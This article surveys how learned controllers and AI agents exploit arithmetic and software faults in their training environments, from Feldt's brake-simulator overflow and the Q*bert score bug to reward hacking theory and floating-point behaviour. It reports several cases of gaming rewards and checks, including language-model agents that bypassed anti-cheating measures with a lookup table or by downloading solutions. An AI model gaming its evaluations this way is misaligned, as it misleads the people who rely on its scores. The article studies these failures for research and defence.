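# Learned controllers that exploit numerical and implementation limits of their environment

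## Learned controllers, simulators and computer arithmetic

In 1997 the computer scientist Robert Feldt used evolutionary search, which improves candidate programs through random change and selection, to design control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The search almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, trace these scores to a fault in the simulator. Enormous braking forces caused a numerical overflow, and the simulator then sometimes calculated the force on the aircraft as zero.

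The same thing can happen wherever a program learns to control something by trial and error. A controller is the part of a machine that reads sensors and issues commands, such as how hard to brake or how far to bend a knee, to a physical system that engineers call the plant. In conventional control engineering, a person writes the rule that turns readings into commands, but in a learned controller an algorithm finds that rule, which is called the policy. The policy is often a neural network, a long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

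Running all the trials on a real robot takes too much time and money to scale up, according to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the field. Much of the training therefore takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the plant would move. The environment is everything the policy interacts with in training: the simulator, the code that computes the score, and the software that connects them. All of this is software, which stores numbers with limited precision and range and usually contains bugs.

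### The training loop

At each turn of the loop, the simulator passes the policy an observation, such as a set of joint angles and speeds. The policy computes an action, such as a torque for each motor. The simulator then advances its state by a short interval of simulated time, called a time step, and the scoring code rates the step with a single number, the reward. This repeats until the episode ends. The sum of the rewards is called the return, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. After one or more episodes, the learning algorithm changes the parameters and the loop starts again.

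Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search differ in how they choose that change. Policy-gradient methods, a common family within reinforcement learning, add randomness to the actions at every step and then make the actions that led to high reward more probable. Evolution strategies instead perturb the parameters, once per episode. Martínez, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining*, set out the procedure. Starting from parameters θ, the algorithm makes n copies, adds random noise ε_i to each (scaled by a small number σ), runs every copy for a whole episode and records its total reward F_i. It then moves θ a little way in the direction

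g = (1/nσ) Σ F_i ε_i

which is an average of the random changes, each weighted by the score it earned. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces this family of methods to work of the 1970s and keeps its biological vocabulary: the parameter vectors are genotypes, the perturbations are mutations and the score is fitness. Simpler evolutionary algorithms do without the weighted average. They copy the highest scorers with small mutations and discard the rest.

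Many of the best-documented cases of controllers exploiting software faults come from evolutionary search, but their central point also applies to reinforcement learning. Both methods learn from the numbers that the environment returns, and neither update rule distinguishes a reward earned by good braking from one produced by an overflow. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes from machine learning, provides some direct evidence. It describes a simulated humanoid that learned through reinforcement learning to glide along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. An evolutionary algorithm had earlier flipped a six-legged robot onto its back to much the same effect. The two methods could well differ in how easily they find a particular defect, since reinforcement learning varies single actions and evolutionary search varies the whole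 policy at once.

### Intended and implemented return

Two quantities make the idea of exploiting a defect precise. The intended return J(π) is the total reward that a policy π would earn, on average, in the task as its designers mean it, with the plant's real physics and an exact score. The implemented return Ĵ(π) is the total that the same policy earns in the environment as programmed, including every rounding error, overflow and bug. In symbols:

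J(π) = E[Σ R(s_t, a_t)], where the states s_t follow the true behaviour of the plant

Ĵ(π) = E[Σ R̂(ŝ_t, a_t)], where the simulator computes the states ŝ_t and the scoring code computes the rewards R̂

Here E is the average over chance, a_t is the action at step t, and the sum runs over the steps of an episode. Only Ĵ is available during training, so training maximises Ĵ. An implementation exploit is a behaviour with low J whose Ĵ is high because of a defect in the environment's arithmetic or code.

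Small software faults in a training environment can cause large losses. Let Ĵ(π) = J(π) + Δ(π), where Ĵ is the score the environment gives policy π, J is the correct score, and Δ is the error. Δ may be tiny for nearly all policies, and the simulator may be accurate on every motion an engineer thinks to try. But the search ranks policies by Ĵ, so it rewards error as much as real performance. If competent control can score at most 100 points and a few unusual policies have a Δ of 1,000, the maximum of Ĵ lies among those policies. Training may not reach them, but it is designed to move toward higher Ĵ. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same point about robots, that a learning algorithm will use a flawed physics model if the flaw improves the result in simulation.

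Roboticists have a broader term, the sim-to-real gap, which *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) defines by applying the same performance metric in the simulator and in the real world. Much of this gap does not come from bugs. Most simulators assume, for instance, that an action takes effect instantly, whereas real mechanical parts respond with a delay. A policy that stumbles on the real robot because the motors lag has a large gap, even though the simulator worked as its programmers intended. An implementation exploit relies on code that does not work as intended. Repairing the suspected defect and scoring the same policy again, without retraining it, can confirm the cause. If Ĵ collapses, the policy's score depended on the defect.

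Implementation exploits are a form of reward hacking, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) were the first to define formally, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward function unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This condition is so demanding that, across the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two non-equivalent reward functions can satisfy it only if one of them gives the same reward whatever happens. The argument relies on return being linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. It does not carry over directly to J and Ĵ, because a policy visits different states in a faulty simulator than it would on the plant. The result does show that perfect physics would not by itself make a proxy reward safe to optimise without limit.

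*Correlated Proxies* (2024) judges whether true reward is "low" by comparing it with the true reward of a base policy. In its traffic example, a policy that maximises average speed has autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so that vehicles already on the highway move freely while the others wait. This counts as reward hacking because the true reward falls below what typical human driving achieves. For a control system, the obvious base policy is the controller already in service. By that standard, a policy that occasionally triggers a rounding error but still runs the plant better than the existing controller is not an exploit.

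### Badly chosen rewards and defective environments

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two broad, overlapping categories. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, and behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules misses the underlying goal. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but the environment contains glitches, omissions or unintended interactions that let the policy bypass the task. A flawed reward generally needs to be replaced, while a flawed environment needs a bug fix or a previously unstated constraint.

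In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which reinforcement learning controls small armies in a video game, policies exploited both the reward and the training software. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including their shields, some of which regenerate. The policies learned to let the enemy recover and then attack again, repeatedly. No code malfunctioned in this case. In separate early experiments without those intermediate rewards, the policies ran their units out of the area that the training software controlled. The game's built-in, hand-programmed opponent logic then took command of the units and fought rather well. The researchers closed this second loophole by changing the boundary logic.

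Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers could instead have subtracted points for each hand-over, and that the same behaviour would then have counted as a flaw in the reward. They call the boundary between the categories "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environmental constraints together specify a task. The classification therefore depends partly on which fix the researchers choose.

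Arithmetic faults also make this distinction harder to draw. If a designer specifies the right reward but the code that adds it up overflows, the error appears in the reward even though the designer chose it well. In terms of J and Ĵ, a policy that profits from the overflow is an implementation exploit, because the scoring code is part of the environment and fails to compute what its author meant. The shield-farming policies are not implementation exploits, because the software scored them exactly as written.

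Evolutionary computation has a similar division. Lehman and colleagues separate "misspecified fitness functions" from "unintended debugging", in which the search finds and exploits an unknown bug, and they put Feldt's brake in the second category. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) instead stress what the categories share. They count the choice of training environment, along with the reward, as part of the task specification. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In their view, the underlying problem is a "failure of abstraction", in which the designer made a false assumption about the simulator's physics, quite possibly without realizing it.

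### How computers store numbers

Each computer number format uses a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, so it can represent only finitely many values. How a computer handles a result outside the format's range, or between two of its values, depends on the format and the programming language.

Integers are the simplest case. A signed 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127. Under wraparound, a result that passes the maximum continues from the minimum, so 127 + 1 gives −128. According to *The Java Virtual Machine Specification*, Java's built-in integer operators wrap around without indicating overflow. This could open a gap between J and Ĵ. For example, a robot arm's scoring code might subtract a penalty for energy use and store that penalty in a signed 16-bit integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. A gentle motion that uses 20,000 units of energy would lose 20,000 points. A violent motion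 that uses 40,000 units would wrap around to a penalty of −25,536, and subtracting that negative number would add 25,536 points to the score.

Saturation holds the result at the limit instead, so in signed 8-bit arithmetic 100 + 100 gives 127. This is usually safer for a motor command, because a command that exceeds the limit stays at full power rather than reversing the motor. But saturation discards the size of any force beyond the limit, so the scoring code penalizes a policy no more for ten times the limit than for the limit itself. Saturation also makes the order of operations matter, so (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27 rather than 100. Wraparound gives the correct result here because the second overflow undoes the first.

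Fixed-point arithmetic, common in embedded controllers, treats an integer as having a fixed number of digits after the point. A 16-bit format with 8 binary digits after the point represents values in steps of 1/256, or about 0.004, so a sensor error of 0.001 rounds to zero. A controller that is supposed to add up errors this small and correct for them will add zeros instead and never correct them. Fixed-point numbers can also overflow as integers do, by wrapping around or saturating.

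Floating-point arithmetic covers a far wider range by storing a whole number, the significand, together with a power of two that scales it. The significand of a 32-bit float has 24 bits (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023, *Floating-point arithmetic*), so the format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216. Just above that, the representable values are 2 apart, and 16,777,216 + 1 falls halfway between two of them. The default rule in IEEE-754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, rounds ties to the value with the even significand, so the computer returns 16,777,216. A step counter in this format that goes up by 1 each time will reach that value and stay there, which numerical analysts call stagnation.

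The largest finite 32-bit floating-point value is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so 10²⁰ × 10²⁰ overflows, and under the default rounding rule the result is infinity. A calculation can also overflow at an intermediate step when its final result is well within range. Boldo and colleagues give the example of the distance formula √(x² + y²) in 64-bit arithmetic, with x = 1.5 × 2⁵¹¹ and y = 2⁵¹². The true distance is 5 × 2⁵¹⁰, but y² overflows, so the program returns infinity.

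The effect of an infinite score on training depends on the algorithm. Evolution strategies often replace raw scores with ranks, as Martínez and colleagues note, so an infinite score simply ranks first. An algorithm that multiplies parameter changes by raw scores would fill its parameters with infinities and visibly break. Rank-based training is more robust and therefore more likely to hide this bug.

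Zero divided by zero, infinity minus infinity and the square root of a negative number have no sensible answer, so each produces NaN, short for "not a number". Nearly every arithmetic operation with a NaN input also returns NaN. Because NaN has no place in the ordering of numbers, the tests <, <=, > and >= all return false when either side is NaN. The Java Community Process' *strictfp changes* states this rule for Java. A safety check that raises an alarm if force > limit will therefore not raise it when the force is NaN. A check that raises the alarm unless force <= limit will raise it, even though the two checks give the same result for every ordinary number.

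Underflow occurs when a result is too small for the number format to represent. The smallest positive 32-bit float is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so 10⁻³⁰ × 10⁻³⁰ is rounded to zero. Results slightly above that minimum are stored with fewer accurate digits. A penalty that multiplies many small factors can underflow to zero even though each factor is correct.

These accidents are relatively rare in 64-bit arithmetic, but Boldo and colleagues warn that they can occur very quickly in small formats. The largest finite value in the standard 16-bit format is only about 65,500. Small formats are attractive because they are fast, and neural network training now relies on numbers of 16 bits, 8 bits or even fewer. IEEE-754 provides flags that record when an overflow or an inexact result has occurred, but on modern processors a program can hardly check them without losing much of its speed.

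### Defects in the simulator and defects in the deployed system

What happens when a policy leaves training depends on where the defect is. If the defect exists only in the simulator, behaviour that relied on it fails on the real plant. For example, a variable that overflows in the simulator does not help a real aircraft stop safely. The failure is at least visible, though finding a bug this way may be expensive. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* more or less treats such an exploit as a curiosity for researchers who never leave simulation, but calls it highly undesirable for anyone who means to transfer the policy to a robot. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* gives the practical reason that such policies can damage the robot.

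A recent experiment shows how much the two returns can differ. The simulators in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) were neural networks trained on recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, moving. They predicted held-out recordings accurately, but their 10,000 rows of training data contained no falls. When reinforcement learning trained policies inside the single-network versions, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulator. The flaw came from missing data rather than an arithmetic error, and the test bed was itself a simulation, so the experiment is analogous to an implementation exploit but not an instance of one. It still shows that a simulator's accuracy on ordinary motion is weak evidence of its accuracy on the motions an optimiser will settle on.

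The other possibility is a defect in software that ships with the controller. The defect might be in the policy's arithmetic on an embedded processor, in the code that converts sensor readings, or in the interface that sends commands to the motors. Such numerical code now runs on trains, aircraft and partly automated cars. If the same faulty component was also used in training, the policy may have learned to trigger the defect, and the trigger still works in the field.

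In one hypothetical case, a motor's temperature estimate turns into NaN after a certain rapid sequence of commands. The cut-off triggers only when the estimate is greater than a limit, so a NaN estimate disables it. A policy that gained speed in training by producing that sequence will also disable the cut-off on the real machine. The motor will then overheat while the recorded score stays high, with no sign of a problem until the hardware fails. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a traffic-optimisation system finds bugs or security holes in the real routing infrastructure.

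Evolutionary search has exploited physical surroundings, though in designing a circuit rather than a controller. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to configure physical electronics as an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady wave. One high-scoring circuit was actually a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. These signals were stable enough over the 2-millisecond sampling period to satisfy the fitness function. J and Ĵ differed even though the experiment used no simulator.

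A defect may also enter after training. For example, a team might train a policy in 32-bit arithmetic and then compress it to 8 bits to fit a cheap processor. The policy could not have learned to exploit faults in the 8-bit version, but it may trigger them by accident, which is an ordinary software bug. Faults are harder to detect in components that training and deployment share. Moving the policy to a second simulator will usually expose a trick that depended on the first one's physics, but not a fault in interface code that both simulators call. Finding that fault requires analyzing the code itself or testing the policy on the hardware with independent instruments.

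## How training finds and keeps software faults

Training can find a software fault that nobody knows about. Exploration, the random variation that a learning algorithm adds to actions or parameters, occasionally pushes the simulator into a state that its code handles wrongly. If the fault produces an unusually high reward, the next update makes the actions that led there more likely. Later episodes reach the faulty state more often, and the repeated reward strengthens the behaviour further.

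### Reaching a fault by chance

Suppose that each training episode has the same small probability p of triggering a particular fault, independently of the others. One episode misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and N episodes all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any random episode, it has about a 99.3% chance of appearing at least once in five million episodes. An engineer who checks the same simulator with a thousand random episodes has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it.

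The formula uses a fixed p, but p changes as the policy changes. It can fall, because a policy that settles early into regular, competent motion stops visiting odd states. It rises when partial progress towards the fault also earns reward, in which case the formula understates the risk. If a fault requires six unusual movements in a row and an untrained policy makes each one with probability 1/10, p is one in a million. But if each movement also carries the robot a little further forward, training will reinforce the movements separately, long before any episode contains all six. Once each has a probability of 1/2, p is (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. A hundred more episodes would then trigger the fault with a probability of about 79%.

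Training can find some faults without luck. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists bugs that are common in simulators of drone and communication networks. In one of them, the code computes throughput from the traffic that users try to send rather than from the data that the network delivers. Each increase in the traffic a policy lets in raises its score, so ordinary learning leads policies to exploit the fault.

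### From one lucky episode to a settled policy

A policy that hits a fault once will not necessarily keep exploiting it. In policy-gradient methods, how much an episode changes the policy depends on its advantage, meaning how far its return exceeds that of comparable episodes. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm widely used to train language models, compares each episode with a group of others on the same task and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If one episode in a group of 16 hits a fault and the other 15 all earn the same lower score, that episode has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. The advantage is the same whether the fault yields a thousand points or a million, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap.

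The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which concerns language models, uses the replicator equation from population genetics to describe how a behaviour spreads during training. The rate of spread depends on how common the behaviour already is and on its average advantage. If the advantage stays constant, each update multiplies the odds of the behaviour by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2, twenty updates take a behaviour from one in a million to roughly even odds, since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million. The report compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs, and found that prevalence and advantage together predicted changes in behaviour better than prevalence alone. Under the equation, a behaviour with zero prevalence stays at zero, so exploration has to produce an exploit at least once before it can spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026)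 proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

An exploit's advantage also depends on how much reward the intended behaviour earns. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested this on two small language models that solved problems legitimately for a period and could then return to hacking. The researchers capped how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. With lower caps, both models returned to hacking sooner. With easier problems and no cap, one model never returned to hacking, but the other, which solved fewer problems correctly, still did. A difficult control task may therefore be riskier than an easy one in an equally faulty simulator, because good control earns reward less often.

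Evolution strategies keep exploits in a different way. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter used a version from the 1970s to train networks of about 1.7 million parameters to play Atari video games. Each update ranked 798 altered copies of the network by their score in one episode and moved the parameters towards a weighted average of the best 50. The top copy received about 8% of the total weight, compared with 2% if all 50 had counted equally. A copy that triggers a fault therefore moves the parameters only part of the way towards its own. The exploit is likely to survive if nearby parameter settings also trigger the fault, but may otherwise disappear.

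A thousand such updates amount to about 800,000 episodes. If p stayed at one in a million, the chance of at least one hit would be 55%.

### Q*bert, StarCraft II and five-in-a-row

One of the eight games was Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. In one training run, the evolved policy completed the first level and then began jumping from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the next level, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million before the episode reached its time limit. Lehman and colleagues put the previous best at around 24,000, and add that the game's own counter stops at 99,999, so it must have rolled over many times. Ordinary scoring rewards a player for completing the first level, so it already rewarded much of the behavior that led to this fault.

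The policy could not trigger the bug reliably. *Back to Basics* reports that 22 of 30 evaluation runs scored low, although all of them used the same network and differed only in their starting conditions. The 30 runs averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, but that average describes neither the failures nor the successes. Training selected only weakly for reliability, because each copy played one episode per update and a single success could put it at the top of the ranking. Someone who watched one episode would have had a 73% chance of missing the bug, and someone who watched ten would still have had about a 4.5% chance.

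Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that players later reproduced the bug on an original Atari console. The fault is therefore in the game, not the emulator, so running the policy in a second emulator would not have shown the bug to be an emulator artefact.

The same experiments produced another Q*bert trick, in which the player repeatedly lures an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it. According to the preprint, the player loses a life but earns enough points for the kill to gain a new one, which would make the trick a strange but valid strategy. The conference version instead attributes the trick to a known bug, in which the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. That would make it an implementation exploit. The score alone could not show which explanation was correct.

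Reinforcement learning produced the StarCraft II policies that handed their units over to the game's built-in AI, and it probably needed much less luck to find this exploit. A unit only had to keep walking to leave the area that the training software controlled, while winning as intended required several independently controlled units to learn precise movements and coordinate their attacks. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls in Dharna and colleagues that rewards were going up and training seemed to be going as planned. The team discovered the hand-over only when it looked at how the units behaved. The reward curve could not have revealed it, since the exploit and real progress both increase reward.

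Learning curves can also miss faults that no policy exploits. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) inserted errors into the connection between environment and learning algorithm. In 888 of 900 runs, the final parameters differed from those of a fault-free run with the same random seed. On Pendulum, a standard control task, 255 runs passed two checks on their learning curves, yet five of these scored more than three standard deviations below the fault-free runs. There were only 13 fault-free runs for comparison, so those five may just have had unlucky seeds.

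The third case involves memory limits. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. Most students submitted conventional search programs, but one submitted a neural network he or she had evolved. Lehman and colleagues explain that the network encoded its chosen square through units with an exponential activation function. Such units can produce a huge range of coordinates, since an input of 5 gives about 148 and an input of 15 gives about 3.3 million. The network evolved to move immediately to a very distant square, which won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

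In a program that stores the board as a full grid, a move to a square 100,000 columns and 100,000 rows away would require ten billion cells, or ten gigabytes at one byte per cell. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed almost no extra memory. The fault was in the opponents' code, which was part of the environment because it helped decide the score.

### Do more capable policies exploit more?

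The standard early experiments on this question concern badly chosen rewards. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train policies in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained the policies on nine flawed "proxy" rewards that they had written, and measured the results with a separate true reward. To vary capability, they changed the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some settings they also varied training length, action precision or observation quality.

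In five of the nine cases, the policies earned low true reward. In four of those five, true reward fell abruptly as the networks grew, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In one traffic task, the policies were rewarded for high average speed instead of the true goal of short commutes. Smaller networks slowed the other cars slightly so that a car could merge from the on-ramp, but larger networks blocked the ramp, as in the traffic example from *Correlated Proxies*. Someone extrapolating a smooth trend from the smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

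When the researchers rounded the traffic policy's accelerations to finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In most cases, proxy and true reward were positively correlated across 30 episodes, even for trained policies that scored poorly on the true reward, so the proxies were not obviously bad.

Because the abrupt changes were hard to predict, Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward. Their detectors run a suspect policy, compare its action probabilities with those of a trusted, acceptably performing policy in the same states, and turn the differences into an anomaly score. The researchers measured how often a bad policy scored higher than an acceptable one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. One detector reached 88.9% on a traffic task but only 45.2% on the COVID task. Another reached 88.1% on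 the COVID task and 57.1% on a different traffic task. All three detectors fell below 60% on at least one task, and each test set contained only 10 to 23 policies.

These methods measure how unusual a policy's actions are, so they could also miss an implementation exploit that needs only a small change in a command, and they could flag a policy that differs from the trusted one because it is better. Pan and colleagues warn that penalising whatever a detector flags during training will optimise the policy against the detector.

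Newer evidence comes mostly from language models that write software or use tools, and it does not support a simple rule that more capable models exploit more. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding models' results on tests they can see with their results on hidden tests. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones more often built software that worked, so they had smaller gaps between the two results, though even the strongest had one.

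*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports partly contrary evidence. It associates additional reinforcement learning with substantially higher rates of exploitation, and some models that never cheated on standard tasks cheated on harder versions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games and also found that hacking generally increased with difficulty. When models kept a memory from game to game, hacking tended to recur once it had started.

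These results are consistent if a more capable policy can find more exploits but also has less to gain from them, because it can do the intended task more often. Pan and colleagues mostly saw the first effect, because their proxies kept rewarding the wrong behaviour however good the policy became. *SpecBench* compares finished models of different strengths, and a model that can write the correct program passes the visible tests without an exploit.

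### From flawed rewards to flawed code

Whether Pan and colleagues' result applies to a software fault depends on how the reward changes as the policy approaches the fault. A flawed reward often increases slightly with each small step in the wrong direction, so a larger network or more precise actions can take the policy further. The throughput bug works the same way, so the result should carry over to it. An overflow may add nothing to the reward until a number crosses a limit, and then add a great deal. A policy gains nothing by getting closer to that limit unless another part of the reward happens to increase in the same direction. Finding such a fault probably depends more on the number of episodes and the breadth of exploration than on the size of the network.

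The older cases suggest that a weak optimiser is often enough to find a software fault. Feldt's evolutionary search found the overflow in his aircraft-brake simulator almost immediately, and the five-in-a-row network also dates from 1997.

Pan and colleagues encountered one software fault. In Riverraid, they rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks generally flew better and scored well on both measures. But some policies triggered a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continued, which earned a high reward for peaceful survival. They do not relate this exploit to network size, so it is not evidence that their trend extends to software faults. None of the studies described here tested this directly by putting a known arithmetic fault into a simulator and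 training policies of different sizes on it.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that as models become more capable, they move from exploiting superficial features of the reward to exploiting tools, tests and logs. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) documented such faults in detail in *Avalon-M1*. They used reinforcement learning to train teams of language-model agents in 147 environments, and merged 305 fixes across 114 of the environments' code repositories. Most of the faults were leaked answers and weak grading code rather than numerical errors, but the team also fixed broken tasks or incorrect grading in 34 environments, including mistakes in unit scaling. They first noticed many types of fault in training episodes rather than in code review, but did not test whether larger models found more faults.

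A language model that has learned from public code how version-control systems work does not have to discover a repository's history through random variation. For a fault that exposes this history, p may therefore be high from the first episode.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple repairs to the environment cut the rate of exploitation from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. But when a repair blocks only one route, training can lead to another. After designers enclosed the playing area in a hide-and-seek game, for example, reinforcement-learning policies turned to faults in the physics engine. When Zarov and colleagues removed the solutions from the history of one set of programming tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded them from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

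Another task that Zarov and colleagues set was to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. One agent instead ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the outputs in a table. The environment renamed variables and changed the spacing to catch such tables, but the agent matched programs in a way that disregarded both changes. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Deeper changes to the test programs, such as rewriting constants and adding redundant brackets, made the table fail 98.6% of the time. The researchers conclude that the only complete fix is to generate new test programs for every build.

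## Overflow, wraparound and undefined values

Feldt's aircraft brake controller is the best-known example of a controller that profits from an arithmetic overflow, but the overflow is poorly documented. Lehman and colleagues, including Feldt, describe it in a collection of anecdotes published about twenty years after the event. They cite Feldt's *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998) for the experiment, but that paper does not mention an overflow.

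### The brake and its score

The brake in Feldt's paper stops aircraft on a runway. Lehman and colleagues place it on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt took most of his requirements from a US Air Force specification. An incoming aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer controls the brake pressure on the drums. Once for every 10 metres of cable, the control program reads how much cable has run out and how fast the drum is turning, then sets the pressure for the next 10 metres.

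The program has to handle aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kg arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, with at most 88.1 million joules of energy. It must stop them within 335 metres. The force in the cable or tape must not exceed 360 kilonewtons (kN), and the pilot must not feel a deceleration of more than 2.8 g. The force on the aircraft's hook must also stay within the aircraft's structural limit.

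Feldt produced these programs by genetic programming, an evolutionary search that builds programs out of arithmetic operations, sensor readings and constants. A simulator, ported from C to Java, computed each landing in steps of 62.5 milliseconds. If the aircraft ran past 335 metres, the scoring code gave the program 80% of the maximum penalty for that requirement, plus up to 20% more depending on the aircraft's remaining speed. It scored the other requirements similarly. The total score was the sum of the penalties over all requirements and test landings, so a perfect program scored zero.

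If a fault makes a dangerous force read as zero, this kind of score applies no penalty, so the landing can be rated the same as a perfect one.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected the search to need many generations, so he was suspicious when nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. Its calculation of the force when the hook attaches to the cable overflowed, giving zero when the force was too large. A force of zero puts no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, so the controllers that braked most violently got the best scores.

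Feldt's settings for later runs suggest why the search found the fault so quickly. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999) reports that each run began with 1,000 random programs, built as trees up to seven levels deep. A seven-level tree made only of multiplications can multiply 64 inputs together. If each input is 100, the result is 10¹²⁸. A random program in the first generation could therefore easily command a brake pressure that no engineer would.

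If the 1997 scoring resembled the published version, a program received 80% of the maximum penalty for a force just over the limit and 100% for the worst possible force. The scoring therefore did little to discourage a program already over the limit from increasing the force, and once the force overflowed, the penalty fell to zero.

### What Feldt published

The controllers in Feldt's journal paper are far from perfect. He ran the search five times for each of 16 settings and kept the best program from each run, which gave him 80 controllers. He tested each one on 10,000 simulated landings. The best failed 392, the worst failed 3,609, and the average was about 1,299. On 22 of the landings, 79 of the 80 controllers failed. These results are compatible with the anecdote if Feldt repaired the simulator before the published runs.

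Feldt's later publications do not supply the missing details. The 1999 paper analyses 400 controllers but does not mention an overflow. His doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), concludes that the braking task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. The journal paper refers readers to a technical report, *An Experiment on Using Genetic Programming to Develop Multiple Diverse Software Variants* (1998), for a fuller description of the experiment. If Feldt recorded the details of the fault at the time, they are most likely in that report. Another 1998 paper, *Generating Multiple Diverse Software Versions with Genetic Programming*, outlines the experimental set-up.

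The main source for the story is therefore the experimenter's recollection. This is good evidence that an overflow produced false perfect scores, but weaker evidence about the exact arithmetic, which Lehman and colleagues describe in two sentences for a general scientific audience.

A fault like this can be hard to notice. In the 1999 paper, none of the 400 controllers exceeded the 360 kN cable limit, and Feldt suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough. The limit probably was generous, since stopping the most energetic aircraft in 275 metres, the target distance in some of his experiments, takes an average force of about 320 kN, shared between two tapes. But a simulator that turned excessive forces into zeros would also report no violations. An engineer could distinguish the two explanations by passing a force of 400 kN to the check and seeing whether it reports a violation.

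Feldt wanted many different programs for the same task so that a majority vote could override a faulty one. In his journal paper, he warns that the evaluation environment must be free of errors, because it is a single point of failure for every program developed in it. If three controllers have all learned to trigger the same overflow, their outputs will agree and the majority vote will select the wrong pressure.

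### How an enormous force could read as zero

Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow, but they also write that numbers too large to store "roll-over" to zero, which is how integers behave. In standard floating-point arithmetic, an overflow gives infinity, which is greater than 360 kN, so the limit check would have caught it.

It is also unclear why the controllers appeared to brake the aircraft very efficiently. An aircraft with no force on it does not slow down, so it should have run past 335 metres and incurred the penalty for doing so. Perhaps the false zero affected only the forces used for scoring, or lasted only a moment, or perhaps the check on stopping distance also failed. No published account explains exactly what happened in Feldt's code, but ordinary code could produce the same result in several ways.

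**Integer wraparound.** A 32-bit integer keeps only the last 32 binary digits of a result. The product 65,536 × 65,536 is 2³², or a 1 followed by 32 zeros in binary, so the computer stores 0. The product of two random 32-bit integers wraps to exactly zero only about once in 250 million times, but a force does not have to be zero to pass a limit check. If wrapped results are spread evenly over the signed range, about half are negative, and a check that rejects only forces above 360,000 newtons accepts all of these. A check on the absolute value still accepts about one wrapped result in 6,000.

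Feldt's control programs could use floating-point numbers, so a wraparound would require an integer somewhere else in the calculation. Converting a floating-point number to an integer is risky when the integer type cannot hold the value, and such a conversion led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Java defines the result for every input, but C leaves out-of-range conversions undefined, so their results depend on the compiler and the processor. The table gives typical results for C on x86-64 processors.

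| Floating-point force | Java, signed 32-bit | C, signed 32-bit | C, unsigned 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2,147,483,647 | −2,147,483,648 | 0 |
| Infinity | 2,147,483,647 | −2,147,483,648 | 0 |
| NaN | 0 | −2,147,483,648 | 0 |

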